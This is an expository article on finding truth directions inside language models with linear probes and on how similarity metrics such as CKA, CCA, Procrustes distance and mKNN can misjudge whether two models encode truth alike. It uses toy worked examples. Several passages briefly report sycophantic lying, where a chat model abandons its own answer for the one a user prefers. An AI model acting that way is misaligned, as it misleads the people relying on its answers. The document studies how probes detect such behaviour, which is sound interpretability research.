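# Comparing how language models represent truth: similarity metrics and their pitfalls

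## Truth directions and the claim that models converge

A large language model handles text as lists of numbers, and researchers study those numbers to find out what the model has learned. Some look inside a single model for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. Others use scores called similarity metrics to compare the numbers across models, and report that they become more alike as models become more capable. One could infer from these findings that different models represent truth in the same way, and may even be converging on the truth. How far the measurements support that claim depends first on what researchers have found inside individual models.

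### From a sentence to a direction

To process a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "The city of Paris is in Japan", a language model splits it into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A token's hidden state can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so researchers usually use the hidden state of the last token, often the full stop, which can contain information about the whole sentence.

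Repeating this for many texts at one layer gives an activation matrix, a table with one row per text and one column per dimension. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 statements about cities, which for this Llama model gives a table of 1,594 rows and 4,096 columns. Researchers then usually centre the table by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. This removes what all the texts have in common and leaves the differences between them.

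In a model with a width of 2, a true sentence might have the hidden state (2, 1) and a false one (0, 3). Their average is (1, 2), and subtracting it from each gives the centred states (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The mean-difference direction is the average of the true statements minus the average of the false ones, here (2, −2). A sentence's score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of its centred hidden state and this direction, which is 4 for the true sentence and −4 for the false one. This scoring rule is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. If the true sentence were about France and the false one about Japan, the same direction would separate the countries equally well. Averaging over hundreds of statements, with each country appearing in both true and false ones, cancels most of the geography and leaves what the true statements share. Logistic regression,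 the other common method, searches for the weights that best predict the labels.

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that does no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher, which happens more often than one might expect.

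### What probes have found in single models

Much of the current work builds on Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and ran them through three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed separate groups when the models' activations were plotted along the two directions of greatest variation. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

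They also tested whether the models use the direction by adding it to a model's hidden states, which is called steering, while the model labelled Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction learned from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33, although the two kinds of probe classify about equally well.

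Such probes might detect plausible wording rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark addressed this with negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", where "France" is a likely next word but makes the statement false. Probes trained on likely versus unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of this kind. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the published results with those of a classifier that uses only the characters and words of a statement. This classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on the number comparisons, so a probe's success there is very little evidence that it detects truth. The more interesting result, transfer between datasets, survived the check. When Garg trained the classifier on numbers and tested it on Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, against 0.97 for the published probes.

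The truth directions that probes find also depend on the model's training. When Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, AUROC on statements about animals dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way training might produce a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then tracking whether a text is true or false helps to predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

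Work from 2025 and 2026 complicates the case for a single, general truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, it was nearly perfect on such statements, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on their negations was close to 0. A single direction worked for both only in the middle layers. On counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on two-city lists reached 0.57. One trained on the five-city task reached 0.82, so the model did encode the information, but along a different direction. Adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also made their truth directions almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements.

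In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, answer questions from seven datasets and trained probes to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes transferred among general-knowledge quizzes, but not between those quizzes and the biology and mathematics datasets. A probe trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh.

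Other studies have had better results training probes on mixtures of datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on more than 40 datasets and concluded that a universal boundary between correct and incorrect outputs may exist. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a single model contains truth directions at every level of generality, from domain-specific to universal. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes generalized well across definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, but failed on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them.

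This disagrees with Azizian's result less than it seems to. Ying and colleagues included every domain in the joint training, and when Azizian and colleagues did the same, their joint probe fell only slightly short of the specialised ones. Prediction failed when a task was left out of the training. Azizian's team also found that adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training on everything together. A direction that works everywhere may therefore be a sum of several specific directions rather than a single signal for truth. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because steering along their general direction made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while most of the specific directions made it slightly better. The effects were small, and the question remains open. Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity is a rather poor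 guide to which probes will transfer. As late as November 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still described transfer between datasets as challenging.

Models differ in whether truth probes trained on affirmative statements also work on negated ones, which matters when comparing models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. The choice of layer may also explain part of the pattern. Bao and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12 and 13. Poulis and colleagues found that around layer 12 the general truth direction is only about as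 strong as one that flips under negation, and that it becomes the stronger of the two in deeper layers.

Other comparisons also found differences between models, though. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), training on several datasets together raised transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 in the much older GPT-2 models. Two versions of the same model can also differ. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

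### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The claim that models converge comes from a different line of work. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of things outside. On this view, an image and its caption are two shadows of one event, so a model that captures the statistics of either must capture something of the event. Huh and colleagues expect convergence to strengthen with scale because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better at finding those that do, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

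Huh and colleagues compared which items different models place close together. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models about which items in a set of captioned Wikipedia images are similar. This agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remainder is noise or a real difference. Their mathematical argument also assumes that every observation preserves all the information in the event, which a caption does not do.

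The Platonic Representation Hypothesis can easily be read as a claim that capable models converge on the truth. Huh and colleagues liken it to "convergent realism", the view in the philosophy of science that science is converging on truth. They suggest that false outputs may become rarer with scale, provided that the training data are rich and varied enough. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, the hypothesis also raised hopes that advanced systems would become easier to compare, combine or align. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, infers that the worst risks of self-improving AI are smaller than many experts fear, because models would only be gathering a limited stock of concepts.

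Trask wrote in response to an experiment in *Plato's Key* (2026), in which Cheng, Liu and colleagues made one model use another's hidden states after little more than a rotation. Other recent work includes LeCun's convergence theorem for one class of models, in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), and a more sceptical re-examination, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

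Philosophers have objected to the wording of the convergence hypothesis as much as to the data behind it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, that models come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data, from a strong reading, that they recover the structure of reality itself. It argues that the strong reading has not been justified. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

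### World model, truth label, truthful output

Much of the confusion comes from using "truth" for at least three different things. A language model may have an accurate model of the world, with hidden states for Paris and Lyon that reflect that both cities are in France. It may have a truth label, which is a feature of its hidden states that differs between a true statement like "The city of Paris is in France" and a false one like "The city of Paris is in Japan". It may also produce truthful output, such as answering "France" when someone asks which country Paris is in.

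A model can have an accurate map of France without having a direction that marks statements as true across topics and sentence forms. Bao and colleagues found no such direction in Llama-2-7B that held up under negation. A model's output can also differ from its internal label of what is true, as happens in sycophancy. Ying and colleagues trained a probe specifically on sycophantic lying, and it distinguished these answers from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.95. The chat model's hidden states therefore encoded the difference even though its output followed the user.

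The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about the world model. Its best-known result uses captioned images, which contain no contrast between true and false statements, so it cannot show whether two models share a truth label, let alone whether either will be truthful. Even a shared label could represent something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their uncontroversial statements, and two models trained on much the same web pages could easily agree about what people commonly believe.

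### Why coordinates do not match across models

Cosine similarity between two models' truth directions often can't be used to test whether the models share a truth label, because it is defined only for lists of numbers of the same length. A truth direction has as many numbers as the model's width, and the four models that Poulis and colleagues probed all have different widths: 2,304 for Gemma-2-2b, 3,072 for Llama-3.2-3B, 3,584 for Gemma-2-9b and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

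Truth directions from two models cannot be compared directly even when the models have the same width. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma-2-9b both have 3,584 dimensions, but the thousandth coordinate in one has no particular connection with the thousandth in the other, because the axes are largely arbitrary. Rotating every hidden state in a model and building the reverse rotation into whatever reads those states next would change the coordinates but not the model's output. Both versions predict text equally well, so training does little to favor one over the other. Some details of real architectures do single out particular coordinates, but they do not give a coordinate the same meaning in two separately trained models. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The truth directions of a model and its randomly rotated copy would have a cosine about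 that small, so a naive comparison would suggest that they have nothing in common, even though the two models encode truth identically.

However, a rotation leaves the distances and angles between texts unchanged. If both models process the same n sentences, row 17 of each activation matrix belongs to the same sentence, even though the columns don't correspond. We can therefore compare the models on whether the Paris–France sentence lies closer to a sentence about Lyon than to the Paris–Japan sentence, even if the models have different widths and axes. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception across model families, deals with the mismatched columns by describing each hidden state by its similarity to 48 neutral prompts that every model receives. Similarity metrics also rely on giving both models the same texts. Some compare the relations among all n texts directly, and others first look for the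 rotation or other map that best fits one matrix onto the other.

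## How the similarity metrics are computed

Most comparisons of language models use one of four scores: centred kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA), Procrustes distance or mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN). Many others exist, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than thirty. All four start from two activation matrices for the same n texts, X from one model and Y from the other. Each score counts different discrepancies between X and Y, so the same two models can be similar by one score and dissimilar by another.

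### Two toy models and four statements about Paris

A small example makes the differences easy to follow. Suppose two models, A and B, each have a width of 2 and the following hidden states:

| Statement | Type | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | affirmative, true | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan | affirmative, false | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Paris is not in Japan | negated, true | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
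| Paris is not in France | negated, false | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

In both models, the first coordinate is polarity: 3 for affirmative statements and −3 for negated ones. Model A's second coordinate is truth. Model B's second coordinate matches truth for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. In effect, it records whether the statement mentions France, regardless of how "not" changes the meaning. This is a simplified version of what Poulis and colleagues saw in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

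The two second coordinates are uncorrelated, since multiplying them row by row and adding gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. In model A, the mean-difference direction is (0, 2), and it separates true from false perfectly. In model B, the true and false statements both average (0, 0), so there is no mean-difference direction, and every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A metric meant to show whether two models encode truth in the same way should therefore be low for this pair.

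### Linear CKA

Linear CKA measures how similar two models are in which texts they represent as alike. Both activation matrices are first centred (the toy columns already average zero). Each model's Gram matrix, XXᵀ, then contains the inner product of every pair of its hidden states, with one row and one column per text. Multiplying the two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives a total that is large when the pairs of texts with large inner products in one model also have them in the other. The same total is computed for each model paired with itself. Dividing the first total by the square root of the product of these two puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1.

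In model A, the inner products of "Paris is in France" with the four statements, in the order of the table, are 10, 8, −8 and −10. In model B they are 10, 8, −10 and −8. Multiplying these pairwise and adding the products gives 100 + 64 + 80 + 80 = 324. The other three statements also contribute 324 each, for a total of 1,296. The same calculation for either model paired with itself gives 4 × (100 + 64 + 64 + 100) = 1,312. The CKA is 1,296 / 1,312 = 0.988, close to the maximum of 1.

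The usual formula reaches the same number without the Gram matrices:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. Each entry of YᵀX pairs a dimension in model B with a dimension in model A, and is large if the two rise and fall together across the texts. In the example, the only non-zero entry pairs the two polarity coordinates and equals 4 × 9 = 36. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 36 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives 36² / (36² + 4²), which is again 1,296 / 1,312.

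Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which dates from the 1970s. Kornblith and colleagues tested the metric on ten small image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights, so each layer of one network should be most similar to the corresponding layer of another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while no CCA-based metric exceeded about 15%.

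That gap did not carry over to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, and the ranking of the metrics depended on where in each layer they took the activations. At the end of a layer, where studies of truth directions usually take the hidden state, linear CKA found the right counterpart 73.6% of the time and one version of CCA 95.2%. CKA's popularity therefore owes much to its results on image networks.

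Linear CKA is unaffected by rotating or reflecting a model's activations, multiplying them all by the same number, or adding the same vector to every hidden state. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Kernel CKA replaces the inner products with another measure of how similar two texts are. The most common choice is exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where a small σ makes the score depend mostly on pairs that are close together. If K and L are the two resulting tables and H is the matrix that subtracts averages, the score is tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH)), where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear and kernel versions in most of their experiments, so most later work uses the simpler linear version.

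### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA looks for a direction in each model such that the texts' scores along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair, with scores uncorrelated with those of the previous pair, and continues until the narrower model has no dimensions left. Nobody needs to carry out this search by trial and error, because linear algebra gives the answer directly:

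1. Centre X and Y.
2. Replace X with an orthonormal basis Q_X, a table whose columns all have length 1, are perpendicular to one another, and can be combined to produce any pattern that the columns of X can. Do the same for Y.
3. Compute Q_XᵀQ_Y and find its singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes. These are the canonical correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.
4. Average the correlations, or average their squares.

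In the example, model A's polarity column (3, 3, −3, −3) has length 6 and its truth column (1, −1, 1, −1) has length 2. Dividing each column by its length turns every entry into 0.5 or −0.5, and the same happens in model B. The entry of Q_XᵀQ_Y that pairs the two polarity columns is 1, and all other entries are 0. The canonical correlations are therefore 1 and 0, so the mean CCA is 0.50. The mean of the squares is also 0.50 here, but in general it is lower. For instance, correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.50 and a mean square of 0.41.

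Papers differ in which of these numbers they call "CCA". *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) uses the term for a mean of squares over only the ten strongest directions of each model. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers computed them the same way.

Step 2 discards how much the activations vary along each direction. CCA therefore stays the same under any invertible linear map, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and shearing. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) consider this a strength. A good argument for this view is that the next layer's weights could cancel any such map, just as they could cancel a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to scale even if the finished network need not be. They also found that networks with different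 starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that the variances carry information.

CCA also requires the number of texts to exceed the model's width. Otherwise, the model's columns can usually be combined to fit any pattern across the texts, and CCA gives almost any two models a perfect score. For the 1,594 city statements that Poulis and colleagues used, and models with widths of 4,096 and 3,584, the mean CCA would be 1 even if the models had nothing in common. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every metric with CCA's invariance to linear maps has this problem. They avoided it in their transformer test by using 75,804 tokens.

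SVCCA, short for singular vector CCA, reduces the problem by shrinking the matrices first. Raghu and colleagues use a singular value decomposition to find each model's directions of greatest variation, keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variance, and run CCA on those. They regard most of the discarded directions as noise. One image classifier was nearly as accurate with 25 directions chosen by SVCCA as with all 512 dimensions of the layer.

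SVCCA's score depends heavily on the variance threshold. Polarity accounts for 36 / 40, or 90%, of the variance in both toy models. A threshold of 99% keeps both coordinates, so SVCCA gives 0.50, the same as CCA. A threshold of 90% keeps only polarity, which discards truth in model A, and gives 1.00. Truncation also makes SVCCA less invariant to linear maps than CCA, because stretching a direction can change whether it is kept. In general, only rotations, uniform scaling and shifts leave SVCCA's score unchanged.

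PWCCA, or projection-weighted CCA, keeps every direction but gives some of them more weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many canonical correlations between a half-trained network and its final version were still changing after its performance had levelled off. They took those directions to be unimportant and replaced the plain average with a weighted one:

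PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the list of the texts' scores along the i-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The weight αᵢ is large if the direction accounts for much of the original activations. In the example, polarity gets a weight of 6 and truth a weight of 2, so PWCCA is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 0.75. The weights come only from X, so swapping the two models can change the score. Rotating the first model's activations can change it too, because each weight is a sum of absolute values over the coordinates. Only shifts and uniform scaling are certain to leave the score unchanged.

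### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance treats each model's n hidden states as a cloud of points. It is the distance that remains between the two clouds after one is rotated or reflected to lie as close as possible to the other. In symbols, it is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖_F over all matrices Q that only rotate or reflect, where the rows of X and Y are the two models' hidden states.

The best rotation has an exact solution. Compute XᵀY and its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are rotations and Σ holds the singular values. The best Q is UVᵀ. To get the distance, one needs only the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm and written ‖XᵀY‖∗:

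distance² = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

For the toy models, ‖X‖²_F and ‖Y‖²_F are both 40 and the singular values of XᵀY are 36 and 0, so the squared distance is 40 + 40 − 2(36 + 0) = 8.

That number means little by itself, because doubling all the activations in both models would quadruple it. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, follow the standard remedy, which is to centre each matrix and divide it by its Frobenius norm before comparing. The result then depends only on the normalised Procrustes similarity:

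s = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖_F × ‖Y‖_F)

For models A and B, s = 36 / 40 = 0.90. The squared distance after normalisation is 2 − 2s = 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 2. Some papers report the similarity, some the distance and some the squared distance, so the same pair of models could be reported as 0.90, 0.45 or 0.20. Other papers call s the normalised Bures similarity, as Klabunde and colleagues point out.

Another option is to report the angle whose cosine is s, which is about 26° for models A and B. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) likens the plain distance to the distance between two arrows, and the angular version to the angle between them, which, unlike the distance, does not depend on their lengths. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that both versions obey the triangle inequality,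 unlike the usual scores based on CKA and CCA. So if two models are each within 10° of a third, they must be within 20° of each other, which means their similarity is at least 0.94. This is useful for sorting many models into groups.

When the two matrices have different widths, no rotation can map one set of points onto the other. Williams and colleagues either pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or reduce the wider one to its main directions. The nuclear norm formula works without either step, because XᵀY has singular values even when it is not square. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) therefore recommends it as the more elegant definition.

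After centring and normalisation, Procrustes distance is unchanged by the same transformations as linear CKA: rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts. Their scores still differ because CKA uses the sum of the squared singular values of XᵀY, while Procrustes distance uses the sum of the singular values themselves.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

mKNN discards nearly all of the geometry and keeps only which texts are closest to which. For each text, find its k nearest neighbours in model A and its k nearest neighbours in model B, count how many texts appear in both sets, and divide by k. The score is the average over all n texts. The version in current use, which Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) set out in *Back into Plato's Cave*, first scales every hidden state to length 1 and clips extreme values. It then ranks neighbours by inner product, which for vectors of length 1 is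 the same as cosine similarity.

In both toy models, the nearest neighbour of "Paris is in France" is "Paris is in Japan", at a distance of 2, and the other two statements are at least 6 away. "Paris is not in Japan" and "Paris is not in France" are also each other's nearest neighbours. With k = 1, each statement has the same neighbour in both models, so mKNN is 1.00. With k = 2 it falls to 0.50, because the second neighbour is the statement with the same truth value in model A and the one about the same country in model B. With k = 3 it returns to 1.00, because every statement's neighbours are then all the others, so an mKNN score means little unless k and n are reported with it.

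Huh and colleagues used k = 10 on roughly a thousand items. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a weak trend towards alignment, and switched because they considered it too strict. They argue that two models can reasonably assign different degrees of dissimilarity to an orange and Bill Gates, and that such unrelated pairs make up most of a Gram matrix. The argument is sensible, but it means the best-known evidence for convergence concerns only whether models give items the same close neighbours.

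Rotations and uniform scaling do not affect mKNN, apart from a small effect of the clipping, which works on individual coordinates. Changes in distances also have no effect if each text keeps the same k neighbours, even in reverse order. However, adding the same large vector to every hidden state changes the angles between them. The procedure that Koepke and colleagues describe does not centre the data first, so a part of the activations shared by all texts can influence which texts count as neighbours.

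Several other metrics are closely related to mKNN. CKNNA, which Huh and colleagues also introduced, is CKA restricted to pairs of texts that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models' rankings, so it uses similarity values as well as neighbour sets. Cycle-kNN checks whether a text's nearest neighbour in one model has the original text as its nearest neighbour in the other. k-NN Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct texts in the two sets instead of by k. If two models share 5 of 10 neighbours, mKNN is 0.50 and Jaccard similarity is 5 / 15 = 0.33.

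### How much weight each direction gets

The scores for models A and B range from 0.50 to 1.00, and the reason is mostly a matter of weighting. Both CCA and CKA add up overlaps between the principal directions of the two models, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, next most, and so on. Let uᵢ be the texts' scores along model A's i-th principal direction and vⱼ their scores along model B's j-th, each scaled to length 1. The overlap ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is then the squared correlation between the two sets of scores. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the sums of squares of the original scores, which are proportional to the variances. Kornblith and colleagues showed that

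mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (the smaller width)

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

The only real difference between CCA and CKA is that CKA weights each overlap by λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two models' variances. In both toy models, the variance is 36 for polarity and 4 for the second coordinate. Polarity overlaps perfectly and nothing else overlaps, so CCA is 1/2. In CKA, polarity contributes 36 × 36 = 1,296 out of a possible 1,312, which gives a similarity of about 0.99. A perfect match between the second coordinates would add only 4 × 4 = 16. Polarity has nine times as much variance as truth but 81 times as much weight, because CKA multiplies the variances of both models. Procrustes similarity adds up singular values without squaring them, so polarity counts for 36 and truth for 4, a ratio of nine to one.

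Williams and colleagues show that the normalised Procrustes similarity becomes the mean CCA if both models' representations are first whitened, meaning rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction. Partial whitening gives a continuous range of metrics between the two. Choosing between Procrustes distance and CCA therefore means deciding how much a direction's variance should matter.

CCA is the only metric in this example that gives both coordinates equal weight, but it falls as low as 0.50 only because each toy model has two dimensions. In two models of width 4,096, a complete mismatch along one direction would lower the mean CCA by 1 / 4,096, or about 0.0002. A disagreement about truth can therefore have little effect on CCA because the mean includes thousands of other directions. It can also have little effect on CKA, which gives more weight to directions with more variance.

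The metrics can also fail by giving a low score to models that encode truth identically. Model C has the same two coordinates as model A, but its truth values are at 9 and −9 instead of 1 and −1, so "Paris is in France" is (3, 9). The truth coordinates of A and C correlate perfectly, and a probe works equally well on both. XᵀY has singular values of 36 and 36, so CKA is (36² + 36²) / (√(36² + 4²) × √(36² + 324²)) = 2,592 / 11,808 = 0.22. Procrustes similarity is 72 / (√40 × √360) = 0.60. mKNN is 0 because each statement's nearest neighbour has the same truth value in model C but the same polarity in model A.

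| Metric | Changes that leave the score the same | A and B: truth differs | A and C: truth matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.988 | 0.22 |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear map, shifts | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.50 | 1.00 |
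| PWCCA | uniform scaling, shifts | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| mKNN (k = 1) | rotation, uniform scaling, any change that preserves the neighbours | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On CKA, Procrustes similarity and mKNN, the pair that disagrees about truth scores higher than the pair that agrees.

### Similarity as average agreement between probes

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) also interprets these scores in terms of probes. Suppose we give every text a random label, fit the best linear readout of the labels to each model, and measure how well the two readouts agree across the texts. We then average this agreement over many random sets of labels. If the fitting penalises large weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA. If it penalises large readout values instead, the normalised average for models of equal width is the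 mean squared CCA. When half the labels are 1 and half are −1, the readout for linear CKA is the mean-difference probe, up to a constant factor.

The four statements about Paris can be divided into two pairs in only three ways: by polarity, by truth and by country. Polarity can be read from both toy models, truth only from model A, and country only from model B. These contribute 36 × 36, 4 × 0 and 0 × 4 to the numerator of CKA, so the score of 0.988 comes entirely from agreement about polarity. Truth has even less influence on the average in a realistic dataset, because it is only one of the 1,593 independent ways to label 1,594 statements after centring.

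Harvey and colleagues also prove that when the Procrustes distance between two models is small, their readouts are close on average. The converse does not hold, so Procrustes distance is the stricter test. But the guarantee covers only an average over labels, so the readouts for a single label such as truth can still differ, as they did in models A and B despite a similarity of 0.90.

Researchers who care about one particular label can skip the averaging, fit a readout for that label to each model, and compare only those two readouts. Harvey and colleagues suggest this for comparisons that start from a specific hypothesis. With truth as the label, the readouts of models A and C agree perfectly. The agreement between A and B is 0, because model B's readout gives all four statements the same score.

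## Matching the metric to the claim

Saying that two models encode truth in the same way could mean at least five things, and no single metric tests all of them. In the Paris example, models A and C share a truth direction but no nearest neighbours, while A and B share their nearest neighbours but not a truth direction. Researchers therefore need to decide what they are claiming before they choose a metric.

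### Five claims about shared truth

The weakest claim is that truth can be decoded from both models, meaning that a probe trained on each model's representations can separate true statements from false ones. Testing this requires a probe for each model and a set of held-out statements, but no similarity metric.

The claim needs to specify the kind of probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, so that I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0. X is the input, Z₁ and Z₂ are the two models' hidden states, and I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information Z₂ adds about X beyond what Z₁ provides. Models A and B meet this definition on the four Paris statements, because each model gives every statement its own hidden state. Yet a linear probe can't separate the true statements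 from the false ones in model B. A probe that multiplies model B's two coordinates can, because the product is 3 for both true statements and −3 for both false ones.

Another claim is that both models place the same texts close together, which mKNN measures. One can also claim that the two geometries are the same up to rotation, which concerns the distances between all the texts. Procrustes distance and linear CKA are both relevant to this claim.

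The last two claims are about truth specifically. The first is that the models' truth directions correspond under a map fitted without truth labels. To test this, a researcher fits a map between the two activation spaces on neutral, unlabelled anchor texts, applies it to the first model's truth direction, and checks whether the result separates true from false statements in the second model. A map fitted with truth labels could align the two directions by construction. The second claim is that the directions have the same effect on output, and testing it requires steering both models.

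| Claim | Test | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is linearly decodable in both | a probe in each model | no | yes |
| The same texts are close together | mKNN | yes, for k = 1 | no |
| The geometries match up to rotation | Procrustes distance, linear CKA | nearly | no |
| The truth directions correspond | a probe sent through a map fitted on anchor texts | no | yes |
| The directions have the same effect on output | steering | hidden states alone don't settle it | hidden states alone don't settle it |

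Some of these claims would imply others if scores were perfect. For example, if a rotation mapped one model's hidden states exactly onto the other's, every text would have the same neighbours in both models, and any probe for the first model would work on the second after the same rotation. Real scores are never perfect, and even with nearly perfect scores, one claim can hold while another fails, as happens for A and B, which have a CKA of 0.988.

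Truth can also be decodable in both models without their truth directions corresponding. A model D could be identical to A except that true statements have −1 in the second coordinate and false ones have 1. A probe trained on either model would work perfectly on that model. If the anchor texts are questions and commands, which are neither true nor false, they might all have 0 in that coordinate. A map that keeps the coordinate's sign and a map that reverses it would then fit the anchors equally well, and a probe transferred from A to D would have an AUROC of 1 or 0 depending on which map the fitting procedure returned.

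A shared direction may also affect the two models' outputs differently. For example, if a network contains units whose outgoing weights are all zero, a probe can read truth from those units, but steering along them doesn't change the output. Marks and Tegmark found a milder version of this in one model, where two directions classified about equally well but had very different effects when used for steering.

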